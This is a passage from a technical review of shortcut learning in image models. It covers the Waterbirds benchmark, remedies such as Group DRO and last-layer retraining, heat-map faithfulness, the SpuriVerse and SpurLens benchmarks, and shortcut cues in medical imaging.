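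Even without group labels, the Waterbirds validation set can leak information about the test set, because both have the same balanced backgrounds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.9% worst-group accuracy with group labels and 89.3% without them. The labels seem to matter little here, but the paper makes this conditional on the validation set being representative of the test set.

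Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, removed this advantage by weighting the validation pictures to match the training proportions, then chose models by average accuracy. Just Train Twice reached 44.5% on the worst group and ordinary training 44.9%, so the method gave no benefit. They also define a "price of unawareness", the best worst-group accuracy among the settings tried divided by that of the setting chosen. For Just Train Twice it was 1.36, so at least one rejected setting worked better.

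Their explanation is that a network has to unlearn the shortcut, and its accuracy on usual pictures can fall temporarily while it does. Because usual pictures make up most of a skewed validation set, average accuracy can fall too. A developer who stops training when that happens may stop just as the network is improving on unusual pictures.

A partial solution is to decide when to stop training by the accuracy of the worst *class*, which requires only ordinary labels. Yang and colleagues tested several stopping rules across six datasets, comparing each with an ideal rule that always picked the best worst-group accuracy. On average, worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below the ideal when they chose by worst-class accuracy and 15.0 points below when they chose by overall accuracy.

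Waterbirds was not one of the six, and the rule would probably work less well there if the validation set were skewed. The group accuracies in *Just Train Twice* imply that a model trained the ordinary way would classify 84.5% of waterbirds correctly if half of them were on land, but 95.1% if only 5% were. In the second case, the class score would show almost no sign that the model relies on backgrounds.

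In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) uses no group labels at any stage. After training, the method slightly alters each training picture and treats those whose predicted label changes as likely exceptions to the shortcut. Giving these pictures more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

Developers can legitimately use group labels when they already know that backgrounds are the problem. But the resulting score then measures how well a method removes a known shortcut, and it probably overstates how well the method would handle an unnoticed one. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* adds that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not capture all their spurious correlations.

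### Heat maps as evidence

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it appears to influence the network's answer. Colour on the cow and not on the grass may suggest that the network recognises cows. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether that conclusion is safe.

They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small grey pictures, onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The network had to identify which of ten classes the item belonged to. In one version, the type of photograph behind the item matched its class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training pictures. In two others, the shortcut was a coloured square in the corner or a tint over the whole picture. Each version had 20,000 training pictures and two test sets of 5,000, one with the training correlation and one with the shortcut assigned at random.

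To measure reliance directly, they also showed the network the item alone on a plain background, and the shortcut alone without the item. Their measure is

foreground preference = accuracy on the item alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

With background shortcuts, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 relied mostly on the clothing at the lowest correlation and increasingly on the background at the highest.

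They then tried explanation-guided learning, which uses the object's outline to steer training. Two of their methods act on the heat map, by penalising colour outside the outline or rewarding a close match to it. Another, called Sufficiency, instead trains the network on extra copies of the pictures that show only the clothing. They measured the heat maps' plausibility by importance mass, the share of the total colour inside the outline.

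The methods that acted on the heat map raised importance mass by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and shifted the network towards the clothing most reliably, but its heat maps improved only modestly. The methods with the most convincing heat maps therefore changed the network's behaviour least. Dembinsky and colleagues set the strength of each method by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test itself, which favours all the methods, so even the 1.6-point gain may be too high.

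The improvement in the heat maps also depended partly on the technique used to draw them. The training had adjusted maps based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each pixel. Similar techniques showed similar improvements, but the improvement was weaker and less consistent with techniques that cover parts of the picture and record how the answer changes.

A heat map can look implausible and still be accurate. If a network relies on the corner square, a faithful map should highlight the square. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by erasing the picture in n steps, once starting with the most highlighted parts and once with the least:

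faithfulness = sum over steps i of (L_i − M_i) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

M_i is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps of erasing the most highlighted parts first, and 0 if not. L_i is the same, but with the least highlighted parts erased first. The cubed term gives the early steps more weight. With background shortcuts at 95%, Sufficiency improved both accuracy on random backgrounds and foreground preference, yet this faithfulness score fell for all six kinds of heat map. A change in a map's faithfulness therefore does not show whether the network has stopped using the background.

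Small photographs of clothing are very different from real scenes, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But any heat map that shows only location can be concentrated on the object without showing whether the network uses the object's shape or the tint, because the tint covers the object as well as its surroundings.

Heat maps are more useful for finding possible shortcuts, which a paired test can then confirm or rule out. Some researchers cluster large numbers of heat maps, hoping that each cluster corresponds to a different decision rule and can supply the missing group labels. Delzer and Bender tried this with Spectral Relevance Analysis. The method worked poorly when the features were complex or the unusual groups were very small, and labelling by hand is also hardest to avoid in those cases.

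## What the tests show about training remedies and large pretrained models

Researchers have proposed many ways to train networks that rely less on backgrounds. The main ones differ in what the developer has to know beforehand:

| Remedy | What it does | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or subsampling | Makes all groups count equally | The group of every training picture |
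| Group DRO | Concentrates on the group with the highest loss | The group of every training picture |
| IRM and CORAL | Penalise features that behave differently across environments | The environment each picture came from |
| Last-layer retraining | Retrains only the final layer, on balanced data | The group of each picture in a smaller held-out set |
| Random backgrounds | Generates new scenes behind each object | Where the object is, and that the background is the shortcut |

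### Reweighting, subsampling and Group DRO

In the earlier example, each common group had 475 pictures and each rare group had 25. Reweighting makes each rare picture count 19 times as much as a common one. The first training step then gives the background no weight, because grass appears equally often with cows and camels in the reweighted data. Subsampling instead discards common pictures until the groups are equal, which leaves 100 of the 1,000. On Waterbirds it would keep 224 of 4,795 pictures, because the smallest of the four groups has 56.

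Subsampling may help against geometric skew, where a classifier uses the background to make up for the faintest animals in the common groups, because it discards most of those animals. Reweighting keeps them in the training set and doesn't change the maximum-margin solution.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, adjusts the weights during training. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a network with settings θ, the objective is

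minimise over θ: the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

Each group has a weight q_g. After each step, the method multiplies q_g by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose all four Waterbirds groups start at 25%, η is 0.01, and the loss is 0.1 on each common group, 1 on landbirds on water and 2 on waterbirds on land. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, waterbirds on land would have 60% of the weight and each common group 9%. In a real run, the loss on waterbirds on land would fall as the network improved, and weight would shift to the other groups.

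Distributionally robust methods minimise the worst loss over a chosen set of possible test distributions (Kim, Jo and colleagues, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2026). Group DRO uses the set of all mixtures of the known groups, so it protects against changes in the groups' proportions but not changes within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the rare group changed.

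Reweighting methods need some training images that break the correlation between bird and background. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 64.9% to 46.4% when the correlation in Waterbirds rose from 95% to 100%. At 100%, two of the four groups are empty, so there are no such images to give more weight. Pretrained models can avoid this problem because their training data probably shows birds in many other places. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that makes the features of CLIP-type models less dependent on backgrounds, with nearly the same robustness at 95% and 100% correlation.

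### Invariance penalties

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses training data from several environments and looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in all of them. Suppose grass matches "cow" and sand matches "camel" in 97% of pictures in one environment and 87% in another. A classifier that used only the background would do best with a weight of log(0.97/0.03) = 3.5 in the first and log(0.87/0.13) = 1.9 in the second. If shape is right 90% of the time in both, its best weight is 2.2 in both. IRM penalises the background because no single weight is best in both environments. If the background matched the animal 95% of the time in both, IRM would not penalise it.

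CORAL (correlation alignment) instead makes the averages and covariances of the network's internal features match across environments. This can fail to remove the shortcut. If cow and grass are coded as +1 and camel and sand as −1, with equal numbers of cows and camels, the background has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both environments. Only its covariance with shape differs, at 0.94 in the first and 0.74 in the second. A network could remove that difference equally well by dropping the background or the shape.

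In 2021, Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods, including IRM and CORAL. IRM, CORAL and similar methods gave limited improvements and were rarely much better than ordinary image distortions. No method was best on every dataset, but CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of a picture without changing the rest, was the most consistent under spurious correlations.

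### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting trains a network in the ordinary way, then resets the final layer and retrains only that layer on held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. This works if the network has already learned to detect both the bird and the water, and only the final layer gives the water too much weight.

Some researchers found that retraining a model's last layer on held-out pictures helped even when those pictures were as unbalanced as the training set, and called this a "free lunch". In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the original training squeezes each class's features together around its most common group, and that held-out pictures undo this. Their measurements did not support this explanation. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when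 the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but a better balance raised worst-group accuracy drastically.

This also explains automatic feature reweighting, a variant that needs no group labels in training. It weights each held-out picture in proportion to exp(−γ × p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the right label. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.10 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99. Most pictures that the network gets badly wrong are exceptions to the shortcut, so giving them more weight roughly balances the groups. Hill and colleagues conclude that this balancing is the main source of the method's gains.

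### Randomising backgrounds with a generator

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) changes the backgrounds of training images to break their correlation with the objects. One program finds the object, another traces its outline, and an image generator fills in four new backgrounds from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". The network first trains without labels to produce similar internal features for two pictures of the same object in different scenes, and different features for pictures of different objects. It then trains on the labels with Group DRO.

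These are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs. MetaShift is a collection of real photographs sorted by what else appears in them.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The three remedies now score almost the same on Waterbirds, and the 0.1-point lead on NICO++ is too small to matter given a standard deviation of almost 4 points. Generated backgrounds have a clear advantage only on MetaShift. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 21 points on Waterbirds but by only 6 on MetaShift and 1 on NICO++, so a developer who had tested it only on Waterbirds' composite images would have greatly overestimated its benefit on photographs.

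Generated pictures were not enough on their own. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the paired training and used Group DRO on the generated pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, slightly lower than with Group DRO and no generated pictures. The method also uses group labels in both training and validation, so developers still have to label the groups.

Remedies that need less information can leave most of the problem unsolved. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a frozen language model to guide a vision network without group labels. Their unguided network correctly classified 95.3% of landbirds on land but only 12.5% of waterbirds on land. The better of two forms of guidance raised accuracy on waterbirds on land to 20.2%.

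### When several shifts occur together

Outside a benchmark, a background correlation rarely changes alone, as the camera-trap pictures showed. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on combinations of three shifts: a spurious correlation, an attribute value that is rare in the training data, and one that is missing from it. They built 33 combinations from each of five datasets, including simple drawn shapes, faces and clothing, and added three real-world datasets. This gave 168 pairs of training and test data, on which they trained and tested more than 100,000 models.

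Accuracy generally fell as the number of shifts rose. But the spurious correlation was the hardest of the three, and adding the other two to it made almost no difference. The correlation held in 99% of training pictures, so many networks may have relied on it so heavily that they had little accuracy left for the other shifts to reduce. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that those shifts are harmless when combined with the correlation.

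The remedies did much worse than on Waterbirds. The table shows average accuracy. Every trained method used a ResNet-18, and "pretrained" means that the network started from weights learned on ImageNet.

| Method | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pretrained | Real-world data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 64.4% |
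| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 57.9% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 70.3% |

Pretraining added 19 points to ordinary training on the controlled shifts, far more than any remedy did. Group DRO was at a disadvantage here because it can't give weight to a combination that has no training pictures. Jeon and colleagues also tuned every method on validation data with the same skew as the training data, which tends to select poor settings for methods like group DRO.

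AutoAugment, which distorts the colours and shapes of training pictures, did best in all three columns. Its success on the controlled shifts is probably partly due to the attributes chosen, because in two of the datasets the shortcut could be the colour of the object or of a plain background. Distorting colours weakens such a shortcut directly, but it can't change the background scene from, say, a lake to a forest. Wiles and colleagues had also found that the effect of augmentation depends on the attribute. Random colour changes were essential on one set of rendered shapes but reduced accuracy on pictures of cells.

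Jeon and colleagues also tested models that had no training on these datasets. GPT-4o, a 2024 chat model from OpenAI that accepts images, scored 82.6% on the controlled shifts and 45.2% on the real-world data. The real-world score is weak evidence about shortcuts, because one of the three tasks behind it is to spot tumours in tissue samples. Most of these models did little better than guessing on that task, probably because they couldn't recognise tumours at all. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the question, and LLaVA's ranged from 49% to 86% on one set of drawn shapes.

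### Why training-correlation datasets fit pretrained models poorly

Models such as CLIP never trained on the Waterbirds pictures, with their 95% correlation between bird type and background, and waterbirds on land may not be rare in the models' web training data. CLIP is also not given the dataset's list of which species count as waterbirds, so a low score can come from how the classes are defined. A high score shows only that the model can classify birds against land and water backgrounds.

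Comparing the groups still gives useful evidence. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports these accuracies for two versions of CLIP without any further training:

| Group | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 34.6% | 71.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 94.4% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 41.3% |

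In both versions, each kind of bird is harder to recognise on the other kind's background. Confusion about the word "waterbird" would not produce this pattern, because the definition is the same on both backgrounds. So CLIP uses the water as evidence, even though nobody trained it on this correlation. The worst group is landbirds on water for one version and waterbirds on land for the other. A remedy aimed at the group that is rare in the Waterbirds training set could therefore miss the larger problem.

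Land and water are also only one pair of backgrounds. Nobody can list all the correlations in billions of captioned web pictures, so researchers have to identify which cues mislead a model before they can build a controlled test. Two groups tried to find such cues in 2025. One started from a model's errors, and the other used a language model to suggest cues.

### SpuriVerse: starting from errors

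Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pictures in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. People agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, GPT-4o described two new scenes with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without.
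4. Stable Diffusion generated ten pictures of each scene, which people checked.
5. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 cues, each with one original picture and ten generated ones. Only some of the cues are backgrounds. The largest category, at 37%, is errors caused by the most prominent thing in the picture, and another 33% involve objects that usually appear together.

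The researchers tested 15 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original pictures, and the best score was 37.9%. As with ImageNet-D, this is partly because of how the questions were selected. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, and other models tend to make similar errors. The ordinary questions were not selected this way, so the difference of 35 to 67 points between scores on them and on the original pictures overstates the effect of the cues.

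The generated pictures should have provided a fairer comparison, but the researchers also used them to select cases, and ten pictures per scene are too few to do this reliably. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time, there would still be about a 13% chance of it scoring at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue. With three models, the chance that at least one would meet that threshold is roughly a third if their errors are independent. SpuriVerse is therefore better as a varied collection of likely shortcuts than as a measure of how often models use them. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, and the scores don't show how the newer ones would do.

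Warning the models about misleading cues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 42%, and two open models gained 14 points each. Training helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the cues, and its accuracy on cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. That test had only about 25 questions, but a 43-point gain is too large to be chance. The model also became 14% worse at ordinary questions, probably because it had learned to rely less on cues that are usually right.

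### SpurLens: starting from suggested cues

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) looked for cues without waiting for a model to make errors. For each kind of object, they used GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. After filtering the list, they used an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each cue was visible. They then asked a model whether the object was in the picture, using three wordings, and compared its answers on the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. For each object, they reported the cue with the largest effect.

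They did this for photographs with and without the object. A 2026 version of the paper adds Qwen3.5, released that February. The columns show how often each model answered "yes" when the cue was present and when it was absent. COCO is a large collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object present, COCO | Object present, ImageNet | Object absent, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% / 79.6% | 93.0% / 77.3% | 21.8% / 2.7% |
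| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 95.7% / 83.8% | 11.2% / 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% / 80.1% | 98.4% / 91.7% | 13.5% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% / 86.4% | 97.0% / 83.3% | 6.8% / 0.3% |

Every model recognised objects less often when the cue was missing, and more often reported objects that weren't there when the cue was present. Qwen3.5 was less affected than Qwen2-VL on COCO but more affected on ImageNet, so the newer model was not clearly better. Hosseini and colleagues caution against using the results to rank models, because the method looks for strong cues and won't always find the strongest one for each model.

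Reporting only the largest of many effects exaggerates its size, although the researchers found that the effects were larger than random rankings would produce. The photographs are also not matched pairs. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden, and an error caused by that difference would be wrongly attributed to the missing road.

To isolate the cue, the researchers also deleted the parts of each picture that showed the object, before the model processed the picture. Qwen2-VL reported the deleted object in 35% of COCO pictures with the cue and 15% of those without it. The 20-point difference matters more than either figure because the hole left by the deletion can still reveal the object, as in ImageNet-9.

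Prompts didn't solve the problem. Telling Qwen2-VL which cue was most misleading reduced its false detections on pictures with the cue from 9.5% to 4.8%, but also reduced its recognition of real objects without the cue from 91.9% to 88.9%. The model seems to have become less likely to answer "yes" rather than better at detecting objects.

The cause may lie partly in the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Simple classifiers trained on the encoder's output alone recognised objects about 6 points less often without the cue, a drop similar to that of Qwen2-VL as a whole. If the encoder's output already combines information about the hydrant and the street, rewording the question cannot fully separate them.

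### Placing objects in ever less fitting scenes

*How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026) measures how recognition changes as objects appear in less fitting scenes. The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes and pasted other objects into 260 of the resulting scenes, producing 953,862 pictures. Each scene keeps the class of its original object, so a hen pasted into a scene that once held another bird is a close match, while a television in the same scene is a distant one.

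They take the distance between two classes from the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two classes, their distance in that classifier is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they then ranked all the other classes by their average distance from the scene's class.

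Accuracy declined steadily with distance in all 35 models. The drop between the closest and the most distant matches ranged from about 9 to 19 percentage points and averaged 14.5. CLIP followed the same trend as the classifiers trained only on images.

Pasting can't easily explain the trend, because the close matches are pasted too. The researchers checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, including size, position and outline, and none changed much as the matches became more distant. Adjusting for how hard each scene and cut-out object was reduced the average drop to 9.9 points, so nearly a third of the original drop came from which objects were in the distant matches. Adding measurements of the visible edges around the objects made almost no difference.

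The result depends on how one defines distance. Distances from other image models also gave a steady decline, but distances based on word meanings gave quite different curves. "Less fitting" therefore reflects how image classifiers group things, which may differ from how a person would judge the scene. Some scenes, more often indoor or built ones, even made less fitting objects easier to recognise.

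The researchers examined which class one vision transformer predicted from each patch of a picture on its own. In some of the pictures the model got wrong, many patches still gave the right class. The right class was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the model's first choice with its second corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 right answers wrong, out of 75,000 pictures. The researchers chose the rule's thresholds using the same pictures, so it would probably do less well on new ones. Still, the result shows that a network can detect an object and yet classify the picture by its scene.

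### Does scale remove the problem or hide it?

Larger models with more pretraining make far fewer errors on the older benchmarks. They may have learned to recognise objects so well that they no longer need the background, or they may still use it in ways that those benchmarks don't reveal. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) provides a good comparison because it tests the same pretrained models on several datasets. The models include a small DINOv2 with 21 million parameters and a giant one with 1.1 billion. The researchers froze each DINOv2 network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, while OpenCLIP had no training on these datasets.

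| Model and method | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious M2M-Hard, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Small DINOv2, ordinary classifier | 72.7% | 25.0% |
| Giant DINOv2, ordinary classifier | 92.8% | 52.4% |
| Giant DINOv2, classifier trained on balanced groups | 96.4% | 73.9% |
| Giant DINOv2, cropped pictures | 95.3% | 64.6% |
| OpenCLIP, whole picture | 46.9% | 82.1% |
| OpenCLIP, cropped pictures | 64.5% | 85.4% |

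On Waterbirds, the giant model nearly solves the problem without any group labels and beats the ResNet-50 with Group DRO. On Spawrious, it still gets almost half of the worst group wrong. Balancing the groups improves that result by 21 points with the same frozen network, so the network's features already contain much of the information needed to tell the dogs apart. Scale makes the dogs easier to recognise, but the ordinary classifier still relies on the background.

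The cropping results support the same conclusion. Keeping only the part of the picture that the small DINOv2 attends to most, usually the animal, improved all the results in the table. The small network was better than the large ones at selecting these crops. In the newer DINOv3 family, 77% of the smallest model's attention on Waterbirds fell inside the box around the bird, compared with 58% for a model 320 times its size. Attention is only indirect evidence of what a model uses, but these results give no sign that larger models' attention is more concentrated on the object.

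High scores on Waterbirds can also depend on another shortcut, the bird's position, because most of its birds are near the centre of the picture. A method that learned where to look from Waterbirds itself reached 96.1% on the worst group. When Rammohan and colleagues tested only on birds away from the centre, that method lost 18 points and their own cropping method lost 11.

In the studies so far, pretraining and scale greatly reduce the number of errors, especially when the object is easy to recognise, but models of every size tested still respond to the background. This may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any tested here. The newest chat model in these studies, Qwen3.5, was tested only in a 9-billion-parameter version. Testing the leading models will also be harder, and results on one dataset may not carry over to another. OpenCLIP did much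 worse than DINOv2 on Waterbirds and much better on Spawrious, so a developer who had tried only one of the two datasets would have picked the wrong model for the other.

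## Controlled shift tests in medical imaging and object detection

Misleading cues in medical images can include equipment, traces of the scanner and the patient's sex. In driving scenes, they can include a vehicle's colour or its place in the frame. Researchers can test for reliance on these cues much as they do for grass and water, but the results have to support more serious decisions.

### The chest tube

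In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often drain the air with a tube inserted through the chest wall. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs in hospital archives therefore show a tube, and a network can learn to look for the tube. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, credit this finding to a 2020 study by Rueckel and colleagues. Patients who have not been treated yet most need a diagnosis, but such a model is less accurate for them, as Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) note in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*.

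An ordinary test could hide this problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test set has 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 of whom have a tube. The network detects 95% of the patients with a tube and 60% of those without one, so its overall sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 88%. In an emergency department where nobody has a tube yet, its sensitivity would be 60%. The network could also be useless for checking on treated patients, because it might keep reporting a collapse while the tube stayed in.

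A developer can check for this problem by recording which test patients have a tube and comparing the network's sensitivity in patients with and without one. If sensitivity is too low in patients without tubes, the developer should not use the network to decide which new patients a doctor sees first. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tube. Patients with tubes may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see, or the tube may already have partly reinflated the lung, which makes the collapse harder to see. To isolate the tube's effect, researchers would have to control whether the tube is present.

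### Adding artificial cues to X-rays and skin photographs

Boland and colleagues did this by adding cues to real medical images. They took 2,914 training pictures from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, half showing a pneumothorax and half showing no disease. They also used 1,120 photographs from ISIC 2017, a collection of skin lesions, divided equally between benign lesions and a class they call malignant. (That class includes seborrhoeic keratosis, which is in fact a harmless growth.)

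The experiments tested three cues separately. One was faint random noise over the whole image, which imitates differences between scanners. The other two were a small square in a fixed place and a small square in a random place, which imitate hospital tags and medical devices. In training, the cue was correlated with the disease at a strength of 75% to 100%. In the test, it was equally common in both classes.

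The main measure was the sensitivity gap:

gap = sensitivity with the cue − sensitivity without the cue

These are the gaps for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on the X-rays, in percentage points:

| Correlation strength in training | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue in training | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 44.5 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| 85% | 74.5 | 73.5 | 42.3 |
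| 95% | 93.9 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

A gap of 100 points means that the network detected every collapsed lung with the cue and none without it. Even at 75%, when the link did not hold in a quarter of the pictures, the gap was 20 to 45 points.

The noise results are harder to interpret than the results for squares because noise also hides detail. On the skin photographs, a network that had never seen the noise in training had a gap of 40.9 points, larger than the 27.4 points for a network trained with noise at 85%. The squares barely affected a network trained without them, so nearly all of the gap measured with squares comes from the shortcut.

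### Why a clean test set can miss the shortcut

Boland and colleagues also measured AUC, the chance that a network gives a random diseased picture a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and so would relying only on a cue that is equally common in both classes. The table shows the AUC of the network trained with a randomly placed square at 100% correlation, next to that of a network trained without squares:

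| Test X-rays | Trained with squares | Trained without squares |
|---|---|---|
| Squares equally common in both classes | 0.554 | 0.752 |
| No squares | 0.704 | 0.754 |
| No squares, from another institution | 0.688 | 0.737 |

Testing at another hospital, a common safeguard, would have shown a loss of only 0.05, because the network could still rank X-rays without squares fairly well by signs of disease. Yet it was unfit for use. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it flagged fewer than 1% of the collapsed lungs without a square, because nearly all its scores for those X-rays were too low. Before deployment, a developer should measure sensitivity at the threshold the hospital will use, and include test images of healthy patients that contain the suspected cue.

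### A remedy that needs a small clean dataset

As a remedy, Boland and colleagues first train a "teacher" network on a small set of pictures without the cue. A "student" network then learns from the remaining, biased pictures. Small classifiers attached to the layers of both networks predict the disease from each layer's output, and training penalises the student when its predictions differ from the teacher's.

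At 95% correlation on the X-rays, the new method reduced the gap to 37.2 points for noise, 8.9 for the fixed square and 4.7 for the random square. Group DRO left gaps of 98.6, 97.8 and 70.2 points, so it did worse than ordinary training for two of the cues. But the comparison favours the new method, because its teacher had clean pictures, equal to 20% of the original training data, and the researchers did not tune the other methods for these datasets.

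Matching the teacher at intermediate layers greatly reduced the gap. With the fixed square at 100% correlation, the gap was 66.2 points when the student matched the teacher only at the final layer, and 7.9 points when it also matched at five intermediate layers. This may be because a cue affects the network well before its last layer. Noise made the network overconfident from the earliest layers, while the squares did so mainly in later ones.

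These results can help a developer decide how much data to clean and what to remove first. On the skin photographs, even 56 clean pictures reduced the gap substantially. The clean set could still contain some cues if they were hard to pick out. The student did about as well as a network trained on clean data when 15% of the teacher's diseased pictures contained the random square, but noticeably worse when just 5% contained noise or the fixed square. Boland and colleagues recommend removing the most conspicuous cues first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

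### SimBA: a bias that is hard to see

Stanley and colleagues made SimBA, a collection of synthetic 3D brain scans for studying differences between groups of patients that are harder to notice than a square. They separately set the normal variation between subjects, the changes caused by a simulated disease, and a "bias" effect that slightly deforms another part of the brain. Because they know which deformation comes from the disease, they know which one a network should use.

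In the version that Boland and colleagues used, the bias effect matched the disease label only 65% of the time. This rate was the same in the training, validation and test scans, as often happens with a hospital's own data. A network with ordinary training still had a significantly larger sensitivity gap than one trained on unbiased scans. The teacher method reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

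Boland and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stanley and colleagues as evidence that researchers can detect a learned bias in a network's intermediate layers and sometimes trace it to particular layers. The study also supports the view that a network trained on biased data can still learn the real signs of disease. The X-ray results with the random square are consistent with this view.

SimBA can help a developer decide whether to trust a method for finding bias before using it on real brain scans. If the method misses a deformation that the developer knows is there, the developer has little reason to rely on it for a hospital's scans, where nobody knows what to look for. SimBA can't establish whether a product for real scans is safe.

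### Selecting patients instead of editing pictures

Researchers can also control a correlation by choosing which real patients to include. Müller and Berens (2026) did this with CheXpert in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, and the misleading attribute was the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. For a second task, detecting drusen (small deposits under the retina) in cross-sectional eye scans, they added an artificial cue by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail. They also ran a simpler test on handwritten digits.

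Their benchmark compares ways of separating the disease from the misleading attribute inside the network. The network reduces each picture to four numbers, using two (z₁) to predict the disease and two (z₂) to predict the attribute. Training minimises

average prediction loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate. The researchers also tried rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often.

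The table gives the AUC on the original test set, a balanced one and one with the 95% correlation reversed.

| Method | Effusion: original | Effusion: balanced | Effusion: reversed | Drusen: original | Drusen: balanced | Drusen: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
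| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
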